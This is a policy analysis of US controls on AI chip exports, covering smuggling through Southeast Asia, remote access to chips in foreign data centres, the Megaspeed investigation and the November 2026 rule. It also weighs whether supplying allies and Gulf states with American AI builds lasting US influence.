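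The American, Dutch and Japanese rules never matched completely. The 2022 American controls barred US citizens from helping to run advanced Chinese chip factories, but the 2023 Dutch and Japanese rules did not bar their own citizens from doing so. This matters because machines already in China need spare parts and visiting engineers for years. The American rules also target particular Chinese companies, while the Dutch and Japanese controls mostly list types of machine. Components were another gap in 2025, when the White House's AI plan called for controls on them. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used immersion machines to make advanced chips for Huawei by printing the same layer several times, which is slow and wasteful.

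### How smuggled chips travel

Finished chips are harder to control than lithography machines, which are few, enormous and dependent on the manufacturer's engineers. A server with eight AI chips fits on one pallet. In the usual scheme, a company in a third country orders servers, declares that it will use them itself, and then resells them to another company. Someone further along the chain sends them to China. The American exporter may have checked only the first buyer.

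Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, enough to fill more than 80,000 such servers. The high end of its range is over five times the low end, because smugglers avoid leaving records and the only known cases are those that failed.

A case in Singapore shows how quickly investigators can lose track of exported servers. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying about who would use a batch of servers, which may have held Nvidia chips. According to Fortune (2025), the servers had gone from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, but the Singaporean government did not know where they went next and had to ask both countries for help. Local media linked the case to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The charge was fraud because US export rules are not Singaporean law, so prosecutors there can punish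 a buyer for deceiving a supplier but not for breaking a US licence condition.

Washington also asked Malaysia to track shipments of Nvidia servers, and Malaysia set up a task force. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for any export of high-performance American AI chips, according to Fortune. The rule could stop chips from leaving Malaysia, but Chinese companies could still use them there.

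### Training a model on chips abroad

Remote access lets a Chinese developer use chips abroad without smuggling them into China, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. A data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, could buy and install the chips. The developer would then rent them, send its training data and code over the internet, run the training from its own offices, and download the weights at the end. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

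Until November 2026 this was generally legal. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's note, traces the position to a January 2009 BIS opinion that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. BIS confirmed this in 2014, when few people expected rented computing to matter much for military power.

For a year, Chinese companies also seemed able to own advanced chips abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this created an opening for sales to their foreign branches. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that such sales needed a licence wherever the branch was, and had needed one since before the Diffusion Rule.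 Nobody has published how many chips were shipped to these branches in the meantime, and the guidance let data centres keep using them.

### Megaspeed

The largest known case concerns Megaspeed International, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and involves allegations of both smuggling and remote access. The company began in 2023, five months after the first US chip controls, as a spin-off from a Chinese company called 7Road. Thairath Online, a Thai news site, describes 7Road as a major gaming company, while an October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office describes it as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, who became a top executive at Megaspeed.

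The company had no revenue in 2023 and over $294 million in 2024, and its assets rose about 90-fold in a year to almost $3 billion, according to the Associated Press (2026). Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that by November 2025 it had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. More than half were Blackwells, which the United States does not allow into China. If a Blackwell counts as two and a half H100s and each of the other chips counts as one, the total is roughly 240,000 H100-equivalents. If Chinese customers had used all of them, this one company would have supplied about a twelfth of China's compute, based on ChinaTalk's central estimate.

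What happened to the chips is still in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that Megaspeed allegedly let Chinese companies use its chips or sent the chips on to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any Chinese ties. The senator's letter, drawing on a published report, mentions near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, orders routed through a subsidiary of the sanctioned Chinese company Inspur, and a Malaysian data centre where American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes. The boxed chips are consistent with smuggling, since chips must be installed before customers can rent them, but they are also consistent with a data centre that was still being built.

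Renting the chips to Chinese customers in Malaysia was legal, but shipping them to China was a crime. Import records look the same in both cases, so investigators had to visit the sites, and they needed local help to do it. The US inquiry began in 2024, and in June 2025 officials checked Megaspeed in person with Singaporean law enforcement, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. In December 2025 Megaspeed said there was "no evidence" of exports to China.

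The case became a political scandal in October 2026, when the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had discovered a close relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), and had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. China denied any attempt to entrap him. He resigned on 12 November. Megaspeed promised to cooperate with the US government and hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

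Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November at President Trump's urging. Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that nothing showed Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The inquiries continued, including a Justice Department criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a request from Commerce investigators for Nvidia's sales records, and a subpoena from California's attorney general (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure*). By 8 December the Justice Department had linked Megaspeed to a multibillion-dollar smuggling scheme (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). Prosecutors allege that Megaspeed and its Chinese customers evaded export controls to obtain restricted Nvidia technology (Chastain, 2026, *DOJ Targets Alleged NVIDIA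 Chip Pipeline to China Involving Megaspeed*).

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Four days after Huang resigned, the Commerce Department filed its rule on remote access. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal, but Wiley describes the rule as long-awaited, so the scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than the idea behind it. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

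Data centres anywhere in the world need a licence to rent more than about 760 H100s to Chinese companies, and this requirement continues after the chips arrive. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires the owner or operator to get a licence if a data centre starts such rentals later. BIS will decide applications case by case. There is an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses what shoppers or social media users see.

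The separate requirement for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil applies even if no Chinese customer is involved, because BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in those countries. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list. Exports to buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt only if the exporter files reports.

| Example | Licence needed under the rule? |
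|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys chips to serve Malaysian customers | Yes |
| An American cloud company does the same in Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report |
| The American company plans to rent 5,000 H100s there to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| A Japanese company plans to rent 5,000 H100s in Japan to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| The Japanese company plans to rent out only 500 | No |

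The threshold blocks training on the scale of the largest American models, but it leaves room for training with less computation, which Chinese companies have done well. If each of 760 H100s sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, together they would need a little over five months to train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which took 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. A model like Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶, would need about 50 years.

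A developer might also rent smaller amounts of computing power in several places. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning centres networked to work as one. Separate centres are poorly suited to training one large model but adequate for small experiments and for answering customers' requests. The rule also covers only overseas data centres, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside it.

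Most of the enforcement falls to private companies. A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, so BIS expects sellers and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Ownership can be difficult to trace when a customer belongs to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands. The recommender exception adds another problem, because an operator would also have to know what its customer is running on the chips.

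### Partners' responses and costs

Singapore replied within a day. Its government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026). Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The reply was mild, given Garekar's warning in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) that the crackdown could "snuff out" Southeast Asia's data-centre boom.

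The heaviest burden falls on local companies that have nothing to do with China. A Malaysian cloud company must now apply for a licence and wait, while an American competitor in Malaysia can take delivery at once. During the wait, the Malaysian company still has to pay for its building and power contract, and customers who need computing power soon have a reason to choose the American company. Because the review is case by case, the Malaysian company cannot promise its lenders that the chips will arrive at all. Long waits are likely because BIS has a small licensing staff.

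Operators above the threshold that already rent computing power to Chinese companies now have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was outside its rules, and in its May 2026 guidance it did not ask data centres to stop using their chips. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule contains "contestable" claims about the legality of earlier deployments, so some operators may also have to defend business they had thought lawful. Other buyers can see how quickly the law changed, even if many Americans will have little sympathy for companies that made money from a loophole.

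Malaysia and Singapore are on the list even though they had also been helping. Malaysia introduced its export permits, and Singapore prosecuted the server case and joined the inspection of Megaspeed. Washington can fairly say these efforts were not enough, since customs data show that Megaspeed's imports continued for months after Malaysia's permit rule. But if cooperation does not protect a country's supply, its government has less reason to spend money and use up goodwill helping with the next American investigation.

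Under the rule, governments that do not help risk import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system. These threats can lead a government to show more enforcement activity, but they cannot give it the skill to find hidden owners or missing servers, and American officials still need its permission to enter a data centre. Cutting off a country's chip supply would reduce leaks, because the country would receive none to pass on. But local companies would then look for chips elsewhere, and China would sell them its own if it had enough to spare.

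American cloud companies offer a partial solution, since they can supply computing power to Malaysia or Brazil while keeping ownership of the chips. The US government can regulate those companies directly, and they have more to lose than a firm with near-empty offices. But their customers would depend on American companies as well as American policy, and that would appeal less to a government that wants control over its own AI.

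The 90 days end on 17 February 2027. By then, operators with large Chinese customers must have obtained licences, dropped those customers or decided to risk serving them without a licence. BIS will often need help from the governments on its list to find out which they chose.

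## How supplying other countries is supposed to create power

Washington now polices the data centres of several countries that it also hopes to supply with AI. Selling them AI earns money for American companies. Advocates argue that foreign sales also pay for American research (scale), tie buyers to American products (lock-in), give Washington a hold over governments that depend on it (influence) and keep Chinese suppliers out (pre-emption).

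Advocates often combine the four. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation urged the United States to become "the default supplier of AI to the world", a goal that draws on all of them. Egan (2025) proposes in *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report, that the largest computing clusters stay in the United States and its closest allies, while other partners receive computing capacity below that level. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said in June 2025 that it would count as winning if American technology made up 80% of global compute in five years (MeriTalk, *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*). At an event in Pittsburgh, he added that if Huawei had 80% of the market instead, "we did something very, very wrong" (Washington Examiner, *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*).

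The 80% compute target was too easy to meet. American companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, so American technology must have passed that share already. Most of the world's AI compute is also in the United States, so meeting the target would show little about foreign buyers.

| Argument | What has to be true | Expected result | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Foreign sales bring in extra revenue, and companies spend it on research | Better American products | Companies can sell everything they make at home |
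| Lock-in | Changing supplier costs more than a rival's product would save | Buyers stay for many years | Buyers switch soon after something cheaper appears |
| Influence | A cut-off would hurt the buyer far more than the seller, and the buyer believes it could happen | Governments change their policies to keep their supply | Governments refuse and find a substitute |
| Pre-emption | China has something to sell, and the buyer would take it | Fewer Chinese systems abroad | Countries that cannot buy American go without, or buy from both |

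### Foreign sales and research

Designing an AI chip costs about the same whether the company sells one million or five million. If the design costs $5 billion, that is $5,000 a chip at one million sales and $1,000 at five million. The company with more sales can charge less or keep more profit for its next design. It also gains programmers who know its tools, and they write software that makes the chips more useful to the next customer. Nvidia has this advantage with CUDA, the software that programmers use to run their work on its chips.

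By the same reasoning, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) warns that Chinese companies could capture the world market once they can make competitive chips in volume, then use the revenue and data to out-innovate American firms. Like ITIF, Muhaj and Kennedy (2026) worry in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* that broad export controls reduce the sales that fund American research. They add that most customers do not need the most advanced model, so a country could lead at the frontier and still lose the much larger market for AI that is cheap and good enough.

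People who accept the scale argument disagree about whether it extends to China. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said in September 2025 that chip sales to China take revenue from Huawei and slow its progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier the same day that such sales are self-defeating because the chips improve Chinese models that compete for the same world market (Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025)). Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company would make the sales, warns that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Even if Huang is right, his argument against denying chips to China has little bearing on whether to supply Japan or Brazil. Sacks saw "good arguments" for keeping leading-edge chips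 from China but predicted regret if Washington restricted sales to everyone else (Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*).

The chip shortage weakens the revenue argument for friendly countries as well as for China. *America's AI Exports Program*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, puts the largest American cloud companies' expected AI investment at $650 billion in 2026. With that much demand at home, most chips sold to a country like Brazil would otherwise have been sold in the United States, so exporting them adds little revenue. The shortage matters less to the point about programmers, since a student in Nairobi can learn CUDA on a rented chip located anywhere.

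### What keeps a buyer from leaving

A government that orders a data centre full of Nvidia chips also commits money to a building, cooling and a power supply. Its engineers write programs with CUDA and get used to Nvidia's tools. To switch to Huawei later, it would have to buy new chips, rewrite or at least retest the programs, and retrain the staff, all while keeping its services running. Egan therefore regards compute as the most durable part of the AI stack and expects today's choices to shape it for decades.

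Dependence on the chips themselves probably doesn't last for decades. Companies typically replace AI chips after five or six years, and the building and power supply can support another company's chips after some refitting. The main obstacles to switching at that point are software and skills. Those obstacles are lower for inference than for training, because open-source software already lets one of DeepSeek's models run on Huawei's chips.

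IFP thinks cloud services retain customers better than hardware does. A customer that rents computing from an American cloud company usually comes to rely on its other services and applications, so a rival has to replace all of them. A customer that has only bought American chips can run Chinese software on them, which gives a Chinese company the users even though the American seller keeps its share of the hardware market.

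A model that customers reach over the internet is much easier to replace. A programmer can often do it by changing a web address and a model's name in the code, then checking that the answers are still good enough. That might take an afternoon for a simple chatbot, and months for a bank that has built hundreds of automated tasks around one model. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which expresses doubt that the United States can "lock in" its lead, reports that even American businesses are moving routine work to cheap open-weight models and keeping expensive frontier models for the hardest jobs. Foreign customers are therefore unlikely to be more loyal to a single supplier.

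Some advocates make a much stronger claim. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* describes a country's choice of AI vendor as "nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place". Huawei's 5G equipment is a good test of this claim, because Britain and the United States reversed their choice of it. The British telecoms company BT estimated that the reversal would cost it about $646 million over five years. Congress authorised another $3 billion in late 2024 because rural American operators had still not finished removing the equipment.

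Egan cites these costs as a warning about lock-in, and they are high. But a national telecoms company can afford $130 million a year, and a government that is worried enough will make companies pay it. Elsewhere Huawei has kept its customers, and it still makes 30% of the world's telecoms equipment despite an American campaign against it. Lock-in seems to protect a supplier better against a slightly cheaper rival than against customers' fear of the supplier. American companies would have the same problem if their customers came to fear Washington.

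### Dependence as a source of influence

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade gives a country power. Through the *supply effect*, a country gets goods that strengthen its economy or armed forces. The *influence effect* comes from other countries' dependence. If a country can cut off trade with a partner that would suffer much more from the break, that partner has a reason to keep it happy. Hirschman had in mind Nazi Germany, which in the 1930s became the main trading partner of several small countries in south-eastern Europe. The trade mattered far more to them than to Germany. Few people noticed the book at the time, but the economic historian Eichengreen credits Hirschman with inventing the field now known as geoeconomics.

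In the AI trade, the supply effect is what the United States gets in return, such as Emirati investment. The influence effect comes from the partner's greater dependence on the trade. For example, a partner might buy 2% of Nvidia's output but depend on it for 90% of its AI compute. If Washington stopped the sales, Nvidia would find other customers within weeks, but the partner would have nothing to replace its ageing chips with.

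*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extended this reasoning from pairs of countries to networks. Money, data and goods tend to flow through a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to join whatever most others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can read the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect* after Jeremy Bentham's design in which one observer can watch many people. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

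Farrell and Newman conclude that control of a hub is of little use to a government without the right legal tools. One of their cases is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange payments abroad. Egan notes that the United States used its influence to get Iranian banks disconnected in 2012, and that many people credit this with bringing Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal. Washington needed its allies' agreement for this. Farrell and Newman's other case is the internet. American agencies could collect huge amounts of foreign data through American companies without allied consent, but no law let the government force those companies to cut off other countries.

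The United States can stop a sale of AI technology by refusing an export licence, a power it lacked over the internet. An embargo affects a country that owns its chips only gradually, as the chips age, but a country that rents them from an American cloud company can lose access the same day. IFP adds that the cloud company can identify its customers and record how they use its chips.

So the kind of supply that gives Washington the most influence is also what a cautious government should find hardest to accept. IFP suggests reassuring such governments with "confidential computing", which protects data inside the chip during processing so that the cloud company cannot read it. This would make American cloud services easier to sell but would also remove much of the surveillance advantage.

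Egan's comparison of AI leadership to control of the dollar system is only partly right. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a hospital's diagnostic software works just as well if the hospital in the next country uses a different supplier. Farrell and Newman themselves exclude markets such as oil, where there are many sellers and no single point of control. Advanced chips have few sellers and a real chokepoint, but the market for AI models is closer to oil because it has many sellers, some of which charge nothing.

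Evidence that dependence changes governments' behaviour is also thinner than advocates suggest. Egan's examples come from China. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo, China restricted imports of Norwegian salmon, and Norway's share of China's salmon imports fell from about 90% to under 30% in three years. China also banned Australian rock lobster after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. In both cases exporters lost a market, but neither country lost something that its hospitals or banks needed to function, so a cut-off of AI could be a stronger threat. The examples show that China is willing to punish other countries, but they provide much less evidence that the punishment works.

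The economists David Yang and Ernest Liu have tried to measure Hirschman's effect across the world. They find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners and that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Their results cover trade in general, where the United States does not start with an advantage in this kind of power. Chips may well be an exception because the buyer has so few alternatives.

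### Selling before China does

American officials say they want to keep countries from "turning to our rivals". GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) notes that the only rival they mean is China. They worry about a repeat of the Digital Silk Road, a Chinese programme that has built data centres, cables and 5G networks abroad since 2015. Egan concludes from that programme that governments will accept inferior technology when the alternative is too expensive or too complicated to get, and reports that China is already promising local data centres to developing countries.

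The argument applies to chips only if China has some to spare, and at present it does not have enough for its own companies. Egan accepts that the shortage limits what China can export. A government that failed to get American chips in 2026 would be more likely to wait, rent computing power or go without than to get a large Chinese data centre.

Small orders are the exception. Many developing countries need little computing power, and IFP thinks China could compete to supply them by bundling a few chips with other equipment. One percent of Huawei's estimated 2025 output would be about 8,000 chips, plenty for a modest national data centre.

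The Foundation for American Innovation argues that China's chip shortage will end, so the United States should use the time gained through export controls to win customers before China can compete. Denial would then support supply by keeping China out of the market while American firms fill it. But this works only if customers stay locked in after the shortage ends. A country that buys Nvidia chips in 2026 will probably need new ones around 2031 or 2032, when Huawei may have plenty to sell.

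China has no such shortage of models. Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, and GPPi reports that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models have spread widely. Selling American chips does not keep these models out, since a Brazilian company can run Moonshot's Kimi on Nvidia hardware. Rhodium Group therefore wants competitive American open-weight models, as do Muhaj and Kennedy. Those might attract users, but Washington could never cut anyone off from them, so it would give up influence to pre-empt China.

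Companies already have a reason to sell abroad, so advocates of pre-emption also have to justify the government's involvement. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that companies will favour rich customers over strategically important ones, and that poorer buyers lack finance and the expertise to judge what they need. That is plausible for Kenya or Indonesia, but less so for Europe and the Gulf. American companies accounted for more than half of investment in AI data centres outside the United States in 2025. IFP would reserve public money for contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. The Commerce Department's call for proposals named no target countries, which led Just Security to suspect that the administration has no theory of which exports serve its strategy.

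### Threats and reliability

Supplying other countries gives Washington influence only if buyers believe it might cut them off. But buyers who believe this will not build on American technology in the first place, so the United States would not gain scale or lock-in.

A small calculation shows how the two conflict. Suppose an American system is worth 100 a year to a buyer and a Chinese one 80. If Washington cuts off supply, the buyer loses 200. With a yearly chance *p* of a cut-off, the American system is the better choice as long as

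100 − 200*p* > 80,

which means *p* must be below 10%. Now suppose that the American system is harder to replace, so that a cut-off costs 400. The limit falls to 5%. (If Beijing might also cut supply, *p* is the extra risk of relying on Washington.) Stronger lock-in gives Washington more influence over countries that have already bought, but it also makes a careful new buyer demand more reliability before signing. Every time Washington uses its influence, it raises *p* for everyone who is still deciding.

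Muhaj and Kennedy conclude that the United States should treat predictability as "strategic capital". The White House seems to agree, at least when promoting American AI abroad. At a summit in India, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told prospective buyers that American companies would build their AI infrastructure and then "it's yours". A buyer that really owned and controlled everything would have little to fear from Washington, so Washington would have little leverage over it.

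Farrell and Newman expected overuse to weaken this kind of power. When the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman thought allies could do more damage than rivals by leaving the networks, because allies control important parts of them or could build credible alternatives.

Washington can ease the conflict by tying its threats to conduct the buyer controls. If it cut off only companies that passed chips to China, an honest buyer would face little risk and the threat would still restrain the others. The November rule does this badly, because even a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers needs a licence.

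## What US export promotion has delivered

The Trump administration's main effort to sell AI abroad is the American AI Exports Program, in which the Commerce Department selects packages of American technology and promotes them to foreign buyers. The department selected the first packages only in November 2026, so the program has produced few results so far. The big chip deals with Gulf governments were made separately from the program.

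### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program on 23 July 2025, in Executive Order 14320, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set it up. The department launched it on 21 October, the last day allowed, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts. After taking comments from industry, the department accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026. Companies had to apply in consortia, each led by an American "anchor" company.

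Every consortium had to offer a "full-stack" package with something in each of five layers. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* gave examples of possible suppliers for most of the layers.

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure, including cloud services | Nvidia and AMD chips, Dell servers, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds |
| Data pipelines and labelling | Scale AI |
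| AI models | OpenAI's, Google's or Anthropic's |
| Security for the models | Palo Alto Networks |
| Applications | Software for hospitals, farms or banks |

Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), at least 51% of the value of the hardware layer should come from manufacturing in the United States. The company that owns the AI model must be at least 51% American-owned and American-controlled. A foreign open-weight model can also qualify if an American company deploys and supports it, unless its developer is Chinese.

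The department treats the 51% hardware figure as a presumption and can still choose a package that misses it. A strict test might have excluded ordinary Nvidia servers, because factories in Taiwan make many American-designed chips. In exceptional cases, the department also lets a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" supply most of the hardware, or the models, but only for a package sold in that company's own country. A package for France could then include models from the French developer Mistral. This exception is a concession to governments that want to control their own AI and favour their own companies.

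American officials present the chosen packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The sellers may also get faster review of their export licences, introductions to foreign governments and referrals to federal lenders. But the call for proposals does not guarantee any of these benefits in a particular case, and it specifically rules out guaranteeing a licence, so a foreign buyer that chooses a package cannot be sure that Washington will approve the export of the chips.

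Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department designated the first 33 packages on 16 November, although its own timetable called for answering all applicants by about 19 September. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead the 33 groups, with several leading more than one, and that selection gives them access to government support but not an export contract. Press accounts of the designations name the sellers but do not identify any buyers.

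A second route opened on 30 November for companies that have already identified a particular foreign deal, and they need to supply only the layers that deal requires. This makes the programme more practical, since few customers want to buy five layers at once, but it weakens the original idea that customers for American chips would also take American models and applications. Even the first route allows a customer to take only part of a package.

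### Sales that might have happened anyway

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft, not as a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. The concern applies to Salesforce, whose package combines the company's own cloud system, data tools and models with AI agents that can also run on other developers' models (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so if it wins a contract in another, it may be unclear whether the programme helped or the company would have made the sale without it.

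Better evidence would come from sales that a Chinese company also bid for, or from sales in countries that American companies had ignored. The call for proposals says that packages for contested markets generally have a stronger case, but the department can choose a package for any foreign market.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits government advocacy with $383 billion in deals since January 2025, more than five times the figure for the same part of Biden's term. The total is of limited help in judging what promotion has done for AI exports, because it is not limited to AI and presumably counts in full any deal that the American company would have won without help.

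Faster licensing could make a real difference in some countries. On the day the department designated the packages, its Bureau of Industry and Security also filed the rule requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia and three other countries. Faster licensing is therefore worth more to a company selling to Indonesia than it was the week before, though the buyer would surely prefer that no licence were needed.

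### Chips for the Gulf

The Gulf agreements involve far more hardware than anything announced under the export programme. They began with Trump's visit to the region in May 2025, when the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and Nvidia announced plans to supply Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company.

| Country | Chips promised or discussed | Chips approved |
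|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 500,000 a year, in a preliminary agreement that Reuters reported | Up to 35,000 Blackwells for G42 in November 2025; no licence needed for approved companies since July 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Several hundred thousand over five years | Up to 35,000 Blackwells for Humain in November 2025 |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Commerce agreed in November 2026 to authorise them |

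The first approvals were small compared with both what had been promised and the number of chips leaking past export controls. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported nearly twice as many Nvidia chips as Washington approved that month for G42 and Humain combined.

Figures for deliveries are scarcer. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE and had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. On 8 December 2026, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the campus's first two buildings were complete, with 200 megawatts of capacity. That could power about 100,000 Blackwell chips, if each needs about two kilowatts including its share of the cooling and other equipment. This is a substantial data centre, but only 4% of the planned campus and a fifth of Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is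 building there (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026).

#### Conditions and payment

In both the UAE and Qatar, American companies are meant to run most of the hardware. The preliminary Emirati agreement allotted them four-fifths of the chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reserves up to 200,000 of Qatar's 300,000 chips for US-operated data centres and the other 100,000 for the national AI company, QAI. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) Relying on American operators also limits the risk of diversion.

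The Qatari deal also sets rules on who can enter the data centres, who can use the chips remotely and how operators must check their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. The department says its earlier deals in the region had similar requirements. G42 and Humain had to accept security and reporting conditions for their first chips.

Gulf governments have also promised investment in return for US AI. The White House said in 2025 that the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The Commerce Department says the Qatari deal follows a wider economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion. In November 2025 it also announced $20 billion of commercial deals with Saudi Arabia (International Trade Administration, *Press Releases*). Promises this large are hard to check, and it is unclear how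 much of the money would have gone to the United States anyway.

The UAE's help against Iran also contributed to its expanded access to US chips. The Commerce Department's July 2026 notice credited the country with "a key role" in the American and Israeli campaign that began in February, Freifeld reported. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* calls the chips a reward. This is some of the best evidence that access to AI can win cooperation, but it is not very strong, because the UAE has long regarded Iran as a threat and might have helped anyway.

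Gulf buyers have become dependent on Nvidia. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes the region's plans as a huge bet on the company, which made the upheaval in its leadership a problem for Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. Nvidia executive Ruth Berry said in October that the company's plans for the region had not changed despite the Iran war, according to Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*.

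US export promotion has put American chips in the Gulf, but it does not determine whose models will run on them. The companies behind Stargate UAE said in 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the cluster, which should mean it runs American models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, hopes to make AI services an Emirati export, and G42 could offer customers any model it has the right to use. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a model they built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras.

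### Chinese models on American chips

*Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) describes a general problem of which K2 Think is one example. China has no advanced chips to spare for foreign customers, while American chips fill data centres around the world. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than half of the cloud market. Much of this capacity goes to inference providers, which rent chips and sell access to models running on them. These providers offer the models customers ask for, including Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The spread of American infrastructure therefore makes Chinese models available worldwide, which Chinese developers could not do themselves.

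At least 16 inference providers headquartered outside China offered DeepSeek's latest model in November 2026. One was Amazon Bedrock, the model service of the largest American cloud company. Nvidia also publishes resources that help companies run Chinese models on its chips. Feldgoise and colleagues argue that this adds to China's soft power and brings money to its laboratories. For example, companies that serve Moonshot's Kimi K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales must negotiate with Moonshot.

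The number of providers shows that DeepSeek's model is easy to get, but it doesn't measure how many people use it and is little evidence about chip exports. Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, three of the providers that serve Chinese models, are American, and a customer in São Paulo can reach a data centre in Virginia over the internet. If the US stopped selling chips to Brazil, Brazilians could still use DeepSeek. Exports matter more for customers such as hospitals and ministries that must keep their data in the country and so need chips there.

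The November rule on remote access leaves this business alone, because an American or Brazilian provider running downloaded weights is not a Chinese customer.

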